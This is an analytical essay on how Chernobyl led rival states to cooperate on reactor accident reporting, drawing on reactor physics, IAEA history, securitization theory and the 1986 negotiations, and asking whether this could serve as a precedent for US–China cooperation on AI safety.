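# Nuclear safety cooperation after Chernobyl as a precedent for AI safety cooperation between rivals

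## Reactors, bombs and the meaning of desecuritization

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986 led the Soviet Union, the United States and other states to write common rules for reactor accidents during the Cold War. They agreed to tell one another about accidents that might spread radioactive material across a border, and to help when one happened. Over the following decade they also began to let foreign experts examine their reactors. These arrangements did not cover nuclear weapons. The United States and China now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI), since both have reason to fear accidents with AI systems and each sees the other's AI as a strategic threat. Judging whether the nuclear case can guide cooperation on AI requires some physics, some history and the concept of desecuritization from international relations.

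### What a reactor and a bomb have in common

Reactors and atomic bombs both run on fission. A neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and the nucleus splits, giving off heat and two or three new neutrons, which may split further nuclei. Physicists write *k* for the average number of those neutrons that cause another fission. The reaction holds steady when *k* = 1 and grows by a factor of *k* with every generation when *k* is above 1.

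A bomb needs a *k* close to 2 and generations of around ten billionths of a second. The roughly eighty doublings needed to split about a kilogram of material then take about a millionth of a second, so they finish before the metal flies apart. This requires nearly pure material, either plutonium or uranium enriched to about 90 percent uranium-235. A power reactor typically burns uranium with a few percent uranium-235 (about 2 percent at Chernobyl). It needs a moderator, usually water or graphite, to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily.

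A reactor can be controlled because a small share of its neutrons, about 0.65 percent for uranium-235, come out late, up to a minute or so after the fission. Operators keep *k* so close to 1 that the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons. At *k* = 1.001, the power of a graphite reactor takes about a minute to grow by a factor of 2.7; if every neutron came out at once, it would take about a second. Once *k* exceeds 1 by more than the delayed neutrons' share, the power grows too fast for any operator to react. The surge can burst the fuel and flash the cooling water into steam, but a core of weakly enriched uranium breaks apart long before it could release energy on a weapon's scale. The main danger of a reactor accident is therefore the radioactive material that escapes.

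Nuclear reactors and bombs share most of the steps needed to make them and differ mainly in the last ones. The plants that enrich uranium to 4 percent for reactor fuel can, with more passes, enrich it to 90 percent for weapons. Every uranium reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which a chemical plant can extract. The physicists and engineers in both fields train at the same schools.

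The link between reactors and weapons was even closer at Chernobyl. The plant's reactors were of the RBMK type (the Russian initials stand for "high-power channel reactor"), which descended from the graphite reactors in which the Soviet Union made plutonium for weapons. Nikolai Dollezhal, the chief designer of the RBMK, had also designed the first of those plutonium reactors. Both types had cooling water running through tubes in a large block of graphite. The crew could change an RBMK's fuel tube by tube while the reactor ran, which was convenient both for generating electricity and for making weapons plutonium, which requires removing the fuel early. The layout was dangerous because the graphite did the moderating and the water mainly absorbed neutrons, so *k* could rise when water boiled away. In most Western power reactors the water is the moderator, so boiling slows the reaction.

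Chernobyl was a power station rather than a weapons plant, but its military ancestry counts against the idea that civilian and military nuclear technology were separate from the start. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of nuclear institutions, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that political, legal and technical negotiation set the thresholds between harmful and beneficial uses, and that most proliferation crises centered on opposing views of where those thresholds lay. If she is right, states built the rules and habits that keep cooperation on reactor safety apart from nuclear weapons policy, and they have to maintain them.

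### Safety, security, safeguards and the agency in Vienna

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and limiting their harm. A diesel generator that keeps the cooling pumps running when the grid fails is a safety measure. Nuclear security means preventing theft, sabotage and other deliberate misuse, for example by posting armed guards around a plutonium store. Safeguards are checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. An inspector might count the fuel assemblies, compare the count with the plant's records and seal the store. Safety and security are harder to keep apart in Russian and Chinese than in English, because each language uses a single word for both (*bezopasnost* and *anquan*).

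Safeguards are the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began in 1957 after a more ambitious plan had failed. According to *Years in Review*, the agency's own chronology (Wedekind 1997), the United States proposed in 1946 that an international authority own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activity. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a ban on atomic weapons. Three years of talks produced no agreement, and the first Soviet bomb test effectively ended them in 1949. In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan, "Atoms for Peace". The nuclear powers would give uranium from their own stocks to a new agency, which would guard it and distribute it for peaceful use. Röhrlich finds that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and slow the spread of weapons, but also to legitimize nuclear development despite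 its risks and to draw public attention away from military uses of atomic energy.

The agency's founding treaty, its Statute, reflects that mixture. Article II says the agency should aim to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity (IAEA). Article III adds safeguards to keep the agency's help from furthering any military purpose and, as a separate function, safety standards to protect health (Overheid.nl). So the agency had three jobs from the start, and safety was the weakest of them for its first three decades.

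Wedekind's chronology shows how the gap between safeguards and safety opened. Agency experts made their first safety evaluation, of a research reactor in Switzerland, in 1959, two years before the first safeguards inspection, at a research reactor in Norway. In 1962 the agency's board approved basic standards for radiation protection, on which countries could base their own rules. A programme to write codes and guides for power reactors started only in 1974. By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, legally required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the agency's checks on its nuclear material. But governments were free to ignore the agency's safety codes, and no worldwide treaty obliged them to report an accident.

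The agency's early years are also a reason not to give Chernobyl too much credit. The Soviet Union and the United States both sat on its first board, whose first chairman came from communist Czechoslovakia, and Soviet and American physicists served together on its first scientific advisory committee. By the time of the accident, the rivals had been cooperating on civilian nuclear matters for almost thirty years, but they had not bound themselves to tell each other about civilian accidents.

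### The accident

Early on 26 April 1986, the crew of Reactor Four at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, set out to test whether the turbine, still spinning as it slowed, could power the cooling pumps after a loss of outside power until the diesel generators took over. They ran the reactor at very low power, where the RBMK design was least stable, with most of its control rods withdrawn and several protective systems switched off. Shortly before 1:30 a.m. the power surged, and explosions tore off the reactor's lid and destroyed the building around it. The reactor's graphite burned for days. Soviet authorities evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat on the afternoon of 27 April without telling the wider public or other governments why. On 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout, the state news agency TASS admitted in a few sentences that an accident had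 occurred.

Secrecy about reactors was not unique to the Soviet Union. Angela Liberatore's *Learning from Chornobyl?* compares how France, West Germany and Italy handled the fallout, and finds a milder form of secrecy in France. German and Italian authorities restricted contaminated milk and vegetables, and many sources of information competed. The French government released little information and took no precautionary measures, and for about two weeks the French media went along. Liberatore attributes the differences partly to the strength of the French nuclear establishment, which worked on both civilian and military programmes, and also to political centralisation, the concentration of expertise in a few bodies, the media and the green movement, which was strong in Germany. With three countries and at least five causes, nobody can say how much the military connection contributed.

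### How an issue enters and leaves threat politics

Securitization theory, which a group of researchers known as the Copenhagen School developed in the last years of the Cold War, offers one explanation of why officials would treat a reactor accident as a state secret. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures and secrecy seem justified. *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), by the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver, starts from the observation that some utterances are acts, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise." Wæver treats the word "security" the same way. When a representative of the state calls something a matter of security, the speaker moves it into a special category and claims the right to use whatever means are needed to stop the threat. The threat has to concern survival, which for a state means its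 existence as a sovereign unit. The claim to exceptional powers rests on the argument that every other question becomes irrelevant if the state loses its sovereignty.

In the 1995 essay, Wæver argues that something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be one. Three years later, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, by Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, added that an issue counts as securitized only once an audience accepts it as such. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the later literature, describes the audience as one of the least developed parts of the original theory. Its example is Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but got Parliament's formal consent, which leaves it unclear whether the public or Parliament was the audience. Wæver has conceded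 that the term needs a better definition.

The difficulty is worse for the Soviet Union, where no free public or parliament could refuse. Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, reports the objection that the theory fits authoritarian states badly because they have no "normal politics" from which an issue could depart. It seems reasonable to look for the audience inside the ruling group instead, as Wæver does when he explains the revolutions of 1989 by a loss of belief within the communist elites. It also seems reasonable to examine what officials do, since, as Hansen points out, a securitization can become so embedded in institutions that nobody has to voice it any more. Soviet reactor technology had developed within a weapons programme, and secrecy was already standard procedure. On this reading, officials could keep quiet in April 1986 without anyone having to mention security.

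Desecuritization means moving an issue out of threat politics and back into ordinary negotiation and regulation. The 1998 book, as Hansen quotes it, describes shifting issues "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining process", and treats this as the better long-range option. Wæver took the idea from East–West détente. Communist governments treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the regime, so Western politicians who wanted more contact had to make it look harmless. They accepted the existing order in Europe in the hope of loosening it, and bargained over what would count as interference and what as normal exchange. The formula was "less security, more politics". The strategy was meant for dealing with a continuing adversary, so it fits the events of 1986 better than a theory of reconciliation would.

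Of the topics Wæver discusses, the environment is the closest to reactor accidents. Wæver describes security as traditionally a contest of wills, in which one state tries to override another's sovereignty, whereas environmental damage is mostly unintended. The damage is no less serious for that, but there is no enemy to blame. Wæver also cites other scholars' warning that treating the environment as a security issue encourages centralised state responses and "us versus them" thinking, which can distract a country from its own share in the problem. A reactor accident fits this description well, because nobody intends it and the state that most needs scrutiny is the one where it happens.

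Leaving threat politics can mean several different things, and Hansen sorts them into four:

- *Change through stabilization*: the parties discuss an issue in terms other than security while the larger conflict goes on.
- *Replacement*: one threat leaves the agenda and another takes its place.
- *Rearticulation*: the parties resolve the danger behind the original alarm, and the issue passes into open political debate.
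- *Silencing*: the issue drops out of debate altogether, and people who may still be at risk lose their voice.

Change through stabilization is the obvious label for reactor safety in 1986, though how well it fits depends on how the negotiators dealt with weapons. Silencing may also apply, because handing an issue to technical experts takes it out of threat politics but can also take it out of public politics. Hansen argues that the core definition of desecuritization covers only a move into public debate, but allows that leaving an issue to experts for a time may sometimes keep it from being treated as a threat again. The danger is that contestable political choices are then mistaken for technical ones.

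Desecuritization is not always preferable under the theory, either. Wæver, in later work that Hansen cites, accepts that responsible people will occasionally have to sound the alarm "in order to block the worst". This complicates applying the idea to AI safety, which means preventing unintended harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Many who want governments to take AI safety seriously have argued that survival is at stake. Hundreds of experts signed a statement that, as Röhrlich recalls, put the control of AI on a level with the prevention of nuclear war. In Copenhagen terms, that is a securitizing move. It may win the attention needed to start negotiations, but it may also encourage the secrecy and search for enemies that make it hard for rivals to negotiate.

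Comparisons between AI and nuclear governance usually start from the 1957 bargain over promotion and safeguards that created the IAEA. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, cited the agency's creation as a precedent for regulating technology when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. The bargain of 1986 was narrower, since states had only to treat accidents as a shared problem and could keep their arsenals and their distrust. Röhrlich observes that the nuclear order was built from instruments that states were willing to accept, even where more foolproof ones existed. The first question is whether reactor safety really left threat politics after 1986, to the point that governments reported accidents and admitted foreign reviewers even when relations were bad. The second is whether AI safety could do the same, when the companies and governments that would have to report an accident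 are also racing one another for the technology.

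## Fallout across borders as a shared vulnerability

It took very little radioactive material, by weight, for a reactor fire in Ukraine to affect farmers in Wales and Norway. *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), a review by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), estimates that the reactor released about 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 85 of caesium-137. A petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second. These amounts weigh roughly 400 grams for iodine-131 and 27 kilograms for caesium-137.

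### From the reactor into food

Both substances are fission products that had built up in the fuel. They evaporate at temperatures far below that of a burning core, so the heat drove them out as gas and fine particles, and the hot air above the fire lifted them. Strontium and plutonium are less volatile and mostly stayed in larger particles. The IAEA found that most of these fell within 100 kilometres. The major releases lasted ten days. The wind blew first to the west and north and later in every direction, so contaminated air reached different countries on different days.

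Rain mainly determined where the material landed. In Sweden, some of the heaviest fallout was around Gävle, about 1,300 kilometres from Chernobyl, while the far north got very little. SSI's *Chernobyl* (1986), an early account by Sweden's radiation protection institute, reports more than 85,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre around Gävle, with local peaks of 200,000. Those peaks were over a hundred times the average from all past weapons tests.

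Soviet authorities counted land as contaminated if it had more than 37,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre. By that measure, UNSCEAR puts the contaminated area at 150,000 square kilometres in the Soviet Union and 45,000 in the rest of Europe. SSI (1996) calculated that more than a tenth of all the caesium-137 fell on the Nordic countries.

Iodine-131 reached people mainly through milk, after it settled on pasture and cows ate the grass. The human thyroid gland collects iodine, and children received the highest doses because they drink a lot of milk and have small thyroids. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so it was dangerous for weeks, whereas caesium-137 has a half-life of thirty years. The body treats caesium like potassium and spreads it through the muscles, so it turns up in meat as well as milk. How much caesium enters the food chain depends heavily on the soil. In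 the peaty uplands of Britain, it passed easily from the ground into grass and then into sheep, as the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports* (2018) explain. Reindeer were even more contaminated because in winter they live largely on lichen, which has no roots and absorbs fallout directly from air and rain.

### How Sweden found the accident

Some of SSI's 25 automatic measuring stations, which dated from the bomb tests of around 1960, registered rising radiation on Sunday 27 April. SSI began to collect their readings systematically only the next day, after employees with contaminated shoes set off radiation monitors at the Forsmark nuclear power plant north of Stockholm. The plant's managers suspected their own reactors and sent about 800 people away, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. But readings inside the reactor buildings were normal,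 and Finland, Denmark and a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast also reported raised levels.

The National Defence Research Institute identified the source using its network of very sensitive air filters, designed to check that countries were keeping to nuclear test bans. At 12.15 the institute heard about the supposed leak at Forsmark and analysed its latest filter from Stockholm. The proportions of radioactive substances showed that they came from a reactor accident. For example, caesium-134 builds up in reactor fuel over months, whereas a bomb makes almost none, and a filter exposed near Stockholm that week held about half as much caesium-134 as caesium-137. *Utveckling, övervakning och åtgärder när det gäller radioaktivt cesium i renar* (Åhman, 2005), a Swedish review of caesium in reindeer, describes using the same ratio to distinguish Chernobyl's caesium from what the bomb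 tests had left.

Weather data showed where the fallout had come from. Each morning the defence institute received calculations of the path that the air over Stockholm had taken, and that day's path led back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. This ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. SSI had this result at about one o'clock, three hours after the first call from Forsmark. Moscow denied any accident that afternoon. Christer Persson, a meteorologist who had made a separate calculation without telling any superiors, told Kyiv Post of the fear that, if the model was wrong, it might have caused a serious political crisis. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening.

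Other countries could detect the Chernobyl accident without inspecting anything in the Soviet Union, because the fallout that did the damage was also evidence they could collect on their own territory. A government can therefore expect to hide a large release from its neighbours for a few days at most. This means governments give up less by promising to report such accidents, because silence will probably fail anyway, and the promise is easier to check. An accident with an AI system may leave no comparable trace outside the company where it happens.

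The Swedish evidence came two days after the explosion and could not show why the reactor had failed or how long the release would last, so other governments needed Soviet help. The Soviet Union also needed their help to estimate the total release. Soviet scientists presented their first estimate in Vienna in August 1986, based on air samples and on fallout within Soviet territory. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022), participants at the meeting suggested that including fallout abroad would make the figure significantly higher, and later studies supported them, at least for caesium.

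Much of the equipment also came from the arms race. The air filters were there to detect weapons tests, and the aircraft that sampled the cloud over the Baltic that afternoon were fighter jets. The civilian accident came to light so quickly partly because neighbouring countries were already monitoring for weapons tests. Countries have since built networks for reactor accidents, such as Norway's 35 warning stations (DSA, 2026).

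### What the fallout cost other countries

The accident affected trade first. In May 1986 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, banned meat, live animals and produce from the Soviet bloc until the end of the month. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning* reported that Poland put its losses at $35 million or more. Moscow called the ban discrimination, and the complaint had some basis, since the Community had failed to agree on a radiation limit for food from its own members. An accident in another country thus harmed Poland through both the fallout and its customers' reaction.

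The British restrictions lasted longest in Wales and northern England. At their widest they covered 9,800 farm holdings and more than four million sheep. Before a farmer could move sheep out of a restricted area, each animal had to be checked with a radiation detector. Those above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram were marked with dye, put on cleaner feed and barred from slaughter for three months. The farmer received £1.30 per sheep, a rate that never rose. *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012) reports that 335 farms were still under restriction after 26 years, at a public cost of about £655,000 a year. By then, someone who ate a lot of lamb from these hills would have received at most about a fifth of the usual yearly radiation dose limit for the public. The controls ended on 1 June 2012.

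Norway was hit harder. It had no working plan for a nuclear emergency in 1986, according to *The co-expertise experience in Norway after the Chornobyl accident* (Tomkiv, Oughton and Skuterud, 2026). By July some reindeer carried 90,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, against a legal limit of 600. The government banned reindeer meat from central and southern Norway, had the carcasses destroyed and compensated the herders. In November it raised the limit to 6,000, because 85 percent of the country's reindeer meat would have been wasted under the old one and most Norwegians ate only about half a kilogram a year. The South Sámi number around 2,000 in Norway and Sweden, and many live by herding. They got replacement meat from the north, but without the blood, organs and other parts they used for traditional food and handicrafts, and parents worried that their children would not learn the customs.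 Norway kept limits on caesium in food until 1 January 2025, according to *Radioaktivitet i norsk mat* (Komperød, Østmo and colleagues, 2026).

Sweden's limit for reindeer was 300 becquerels per kilogram in the first year, and Åhman reports that 78 percent of the slaughtered animals exceeded it. The authorities then raised the limit to 1,500, which greatly reduced the amount of meat discarded. For several years, a carcass with 3,000 becquerels per kilogram could legally be sold as food in Norway but not in Sweden. In 2004, Swedish authorities still checked reindeer in 16 of the country's 51 herding districts.

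Part of the cost therefore came from the limits governments chose, not from radiation alone. UNSCEAR estimates that people in the rest of Europe received an average of 0.3 millisieverts from the accident over twenty years, while natural sources give a person about 2.4 every year. The average thyroid dose was about 100 milligray in the contaminated parts of the Soviet Union and 1.3 in the rest of Europe. Added up over 500 million people, the small doses abroad come to about as much as the total for the 98 million people in the affected Soviet regions, but it is uncertain how much illness, if any, such small doses cause. Most other countries shared a long and expensive disruption of farming and trade and a health risk that was low for nearly everyone, which was still enough to make foreign reactors an issue in domestic politics.

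### The argument from mutual vulnerability

These experiences support an argument for cooperation that does not require trust or friendship:

1. A serious reactor accident in any state can harm any other state.
2. No state can protect itself alone, because it controls neither foreign reactors nor the wind.
3. Each state therefore gains when the others run their reactors more safely and give early warning of accidents.

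A country's expected yearly loss from reactor accidents is the sum of *p* × *h* over all states with reactors, where *p* is the yearly chance of a serious accident in a state and *h* is the harm that accident would do to the country. Foreign safety improvements lower *p*, and early warning lowers *h*. A government directly controls only the *p* of its own reactors, though good preparation at home can also reduce *h*.

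Preparation had a considerable effect in 1986, so the second step is too strong as it stands. Without a Soviet warning, many European countries took fresh milk off the market or kept cows off the grass, and Poland quickly handed out iodine, which keeps the thyroid from absorbing the radioactive kind. UNSCEAR finds that such measures generally reduced thyroid doses in those countries to negligible levels. In the Soviet Union, advice about milk came too late, especially for private farmers, and many children received high doses. An earlier warning would have helped the neighbouring countries, but it would have helped Soviet citizens most.

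A larger gap lies between the third step and cooperation. Everyone may gain from warnings, but a state that gives one helps its neighbours and gets the blame, and perhaps a trade ban, in return. It has a selfish reason to warn them only if the accident would be discovered anyway or if it expects warnings from others in exchange. The exchange works best between states that could harm each other about equally. Sweden was in that position, with twelve reactors of its own and Soviet reactors across the Baltic. Norway also had good reason to want warnings, but it had few to offer in return because it had no nuclear power plants.

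### Kyshtym and unequal exposure

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant, near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. About a tenth of the radioactivity rose in a cloud and fell along a strip about 300 kilometres long, inside the Soviet Union. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the area over the next two years and kept the accident secret. The CIA received reports of it but did not publish them. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev brought the accident to wide attention in 1976, and the Soviet government acknowledged it only in 1989.

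Kyshtym fits the argument from mutual vulnerability, because without a transboundary release (radioactive material that crosses, or may cross, from one state into another), there were no foreign victims to complain and no foreign air filters to collect evidence. But it also differed from Chernobyl in two other ways. Mayak made plutonium for bombs, so Soviet officials would have wanted secrecy wherever the fallout went. And in 1957 the air already held a lot of debris from weapons tests, which eventually released about eleven times as much caesium-137 as Chernobyl did. By 1986 the last atmospheric test was more than five years in the past, so fresh fission products stood out. We can't tell from Kyshtym alone which of these differences mattered most, but it does show that a state could hide a very large accident for decades when the damage stayed within its borders. Mutual vulnerability gives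 other governments little reason to object to that.

Even a major reactor accident may do neighbouring countries little harm if the wind carries the fallout away from them. The fallout on land from the 2011 Fukushima accident stayed within Japan, as Liberatore notes, although contaminated water reached other Pacific coasts. Distance also limits the harm. Instruments detected traces of Chernobyl's fallout in nearly every country of the northern hemisphere, but serious contamination was confined to Europe. For a country in the southern hemisphere, far from any reactor, *h* was close to zero, and so was the direct benefit of making Soviet reactors safer.

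Most American and Soviet reactors were thousands of kilometres apart, and Chernobyl left only traces of fallout in the United States. Fallout gave European states a strong common interest, but by itself it gave Washington and Moscow little reason to fear each other's reactors, so they must also have had other motives for negotiating.

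## Why Moscow and Washington agreed to negotiate in 1986

Western leaders called for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents nine days after the explosion, before the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had spoken publicly about Chernobyl. Meeting in Tokyo on 5 May 1986, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, adopted a text that the IAEA circulated as *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986). They reproached Moscow for failing to provide prompt information and urged governments to draw up the treaty "with the least possible delay". They also declared that nuclear power, properly managed, would spread further.

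Japan chaired the summit and had planned for both parts of that message. According to The Japan Times' *Japan downplayed Chernobyl concerns* (2017), a secret Japanese plan of 1 May called for reaffirming nuclear power and creating an international system for sharing information about accidents. The words "radiation" and "concerns" were cut from the draft statement before the leaders adopted it. The day after, the government sent power companies and local authorities a memorandum assuring them that it would keep promoting nuclear power, and told them not to show it to the press.

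### Gorbachev's package

Gorbachev spoke on 14 May, in a television address that Pravda printed the next day, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению* (1986). He made four proposals:

1. An international regime for the safe development of nuclear power, with a system for promptly reporting accidents and faults at power plants, especially when radioactivity escapes, and a mechanism for mutual assistance.
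2. A special conference in Vienna, under the IAEA, to discuss these questions.
3. A larger role and more resources for the IAEA.
4. More involvement of the United Nations, the World Health Organization and the UN's environment programme.

He then turned to the "military atom", which he called the main problem of the day. The Soviet Union had unilaterally stopped testing nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev extended this moratorium to 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited President Reagan to meet him without delay, in any willing European capital or in Hiroshima, to agree on a test ban.

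Gorbachev then wrote to Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, and the agency circulated the letter to its members as *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev* (1986). He now suggested one or more conventions on notification and assistance, and was willing to start a provisional notification system before then. He wanted governments to send the IAEA information on the causes of accidents quickly, so that other countries could learn from it. He also proposed an emergency fund, common radiation limits, joint work on a safer type of reactor and, "where appropriate", international verification that countries were following the agency's safety recommendations. The verification proposal went well beyond anything the G7 had asked for.

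In the final part of the letter, Gorbachev argued that if a peaceful power plant could do such damage, the use of nuclear weapons would be far worse, and that the first practical step towards disarmament was to stop testing. He said reactor safety and nuclear disarmament both required broad international cooperation. On 31 May he sent nearly the same text to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, as *Message of the General Secretary of the CPSU Central Committee*.

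So Moscow first proposed a safety agreement and a test ban together, but Gorbachev did not make the safety agreement conditional on the test ban in the speech or the letters. He presented both as lessons of the same accident, which left other governments free to accept one and ignore the other.

### The American answer

The White House did that on the day of the speech. In the *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes* (1986), Larry Speakes said that the safety proposals deserved "the most serious consideration" and that the United States strongly supported prompt reporting of accidents. On testing, he repeated an earlier offer of talks between experts and questioned the point of a leaders' meeting on that subject alone. Officials who spoke anonymously to reporters were blunter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials View Speech as Propaganda*, they dismissed the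 test-ban invitation, which Gorbachev had already made in March, but found the safety proposals encouraging.

The two governments had therefore not agreed in advance to separate reactor safety from weapons policy. One side proposed discussing both, the other took up only reactor safety, and the first side went ahead anyway. Weapons came up again as soon as diplomats had to decide which accidents a treaty should cover.

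It helped that Gorbachev's safety proposals were largely familiar to Washington. In a cable of 15 May, held in the Reagan Library's declassified White House file *Nuclear Accident* (1986), the American embassy in Moscow identified a couple of new features but otherwise recognised steps that Western governments had urged on Moscow and measures that visiting IAEA officials had just discussed there. The embassy thought Gorbachev made the proposals more acceptable at home by presenting them as Soviet ideas. The White House noted in an early draft of its reply that they closely resembled proposals made at the Tokyo summit, but left this out of the published version. That spared Gorbachev an argument over authorship, although eight days later Secretary of State George Shultz did trace the idea to Tokyo.

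Even in their propaganda, both sides assumed that a state owes other states prompt news of a reactor accident, which was the main principle the negotiators would have to write down. Gorbachev accused the American authorities of taking months to inform the world about the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A draft editorial for the government radio station Voice of America, in the same Reagan Library file, countered that foreign governments and the IAEA had heard about it within a day.

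### The Vienna meeting

Soviet officials told Blix in Moscow on 9 May that they were willing to provide information on the accident, and on 21 May the IAEA's board decided to call a meeting of experts, which took place in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986. Valery Legasov, a chemist and deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow, presented the Soviet report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (Abagyan, Asmolov et al., 1986), which he had written with 22 colleagues. Its introduction quotes what Gorbachev said on 14 May about discipline and about cooperation in the IAEA, but does not repeat his appeal for a test ban.

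They disclosed the reactor's main physical characteristics and reconstructed the accident almost second by second. They listed as one of the reactor's shortcomings that the chain reaction could speed up when cooling water turned to steam. They also admitted that the designers had thought the situation that arose was impossible and so had not protected the reactor against it. But they said the prime cause was "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the plant's staff.

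They said almost nothing about a flaw in the control rods. These rods absorb neutrons, and pushing them into the core is supposed to stop the reaction. In the RBMK, most of them had a length of graphite below the absorber. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom. With less water there to absorb neutrons, *k* rose before the absorber arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. On the night of the accident, almost all the rods were out when the shift foreman ordered an emergency shutdown, and the crew felt the first shocks a few seconds later.

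Soviet engineers had known about this effect since 1983, when they found it at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but made none. The flaw appears in the Vienna report only in the list of repairs. Abagyan and colleagues wrote that the rods would in future always stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core, partly to keep the reaction from increasing in the lower part of the core as the rods moved down. A reader who did not already know about the graphite could easily miss what this meant.

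### How the IAEA's advisers changed their account

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the IAEA, wrote up the meeting within a week in its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The group praised the Soviet presentation as "frank and open" and largely adopted its explanation, though it warned that some details would probably turn out to be wrong.

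Six years later the group published a revision, INSAG-7. By then two Soviet committees had re-examined the accident, one of them under Armen Abagyan, a co-author of the 1986 report. INSAG's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) shifted the emphasis from the operators to the design of the reactor, and concluded that the control rods had probably made a decisive contribution. Of the six violations in the Soviet report, only the first survived more or less intact:

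| Violation listed by Abagyan and colleagues in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Too few control rods left in the core | A violation, but the operators probably did not know the figure and did not understand its importance for safety |
| Power fell far below the planned level through an operator's error | No operator error as such; the cause is unknown |
| All eight main cooling pumps running | No document forbade it, though the flow through some pumps exceeded the limits |
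| Automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines blocked | Procedures required this at low power |
| Shutdown signals for water level and steam pressure blocked | Protection against low water still worked at a lower setting; a Soviet commission did not blame the staff over steam pressure |
| Emergency cooling system switched off | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which the staff had |

INSAG-1 had also reported a rule against running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such rule existed. The group had relied on what Soviet experts told it in conversation during the week after the meeting.

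INSAG still called the operators' decisions "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor failed to reach the planned power. But it traced the accident to a weak safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including the designers and the regulator. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, still objected, disputing in the trade magazine NEI the claim that the high flow of cooling water had helped to make the reactor unstable. He had gone to prison for the accident, so he had an obvious interest in how it was explained, but INSAG itself left the exact trigger open.

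The Vienna meeting offers evidence both for and against relying on voluntary reporting. The Soviet side chose what to reveal, and the foreign experts had no evidence to test its claims about rules and procedures. Neighbouring countries could not properly judge the danger from the fourteen other RBMK reactors that remained. But the data handed over in Vienna also helped expose what the Soviet report had left out. Some Western analysts who tried to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet figures found that steam alone could hardly explain it, and they publicly suggested the control rods as another cause. Soviet experts confirmed the control rod effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987.

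### Weighing the motives

Washington probably wanted a treaty because it would commit Moscow to a duty that Moscow had just neglected and would require almost no sacrifice from the United States. Mutual vulnerability explains little of Washington's interest. The accident had damaged the Soviet Union's reputation and the prospects of its nuclear industry, and cooperation promised to help with both. These explanations are inferences from public texts and American cables, and some have better evidence than others.

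One possible motive was to save nuclear power. The evidence for this is strongest for Japan, because it comes from papers that officials expected to stay secret, and weaker for the two superpowers. Gorbachev said on television that the world economy could hardly do without nuclear power, and the Vienna report repeated the point. In a cable of 20 May in the Reagan Library file, the embassy counted nearly forty Soviet reactors planned for 1986–1990, only six of them RBMKs. It expected Moscow to keep building, but thought that reactor sales to Finland and Yugoslavia were in danger. The case would be stronger with Soviet papers linking the treaties to these sales, or American papers linking the treaties to public confidence in reactors at home. The companies and state bodies that ran the plants had their own reasons to cooperate, which sometimes differed from those of their governments.

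*Repairing Soviet credibility.* The embassy observed that Gorbachev's proposed measures would largely correct what the Soviet Union had done wrong after Chernobyl. It compared the initial silence with the Soviet response after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and saw setbacks in Europe for both the country's image and its arms control proposals. These observations are American guesswork about Soviet thinking. Minutes of Soviet leadership meetings from before 14 May would be far better evidence if they showed members worrying about foreign opinion. The silence about the control rods is consistent with concern for reputation, but equally consistent with a wish to keep the remaining RBMKs running.

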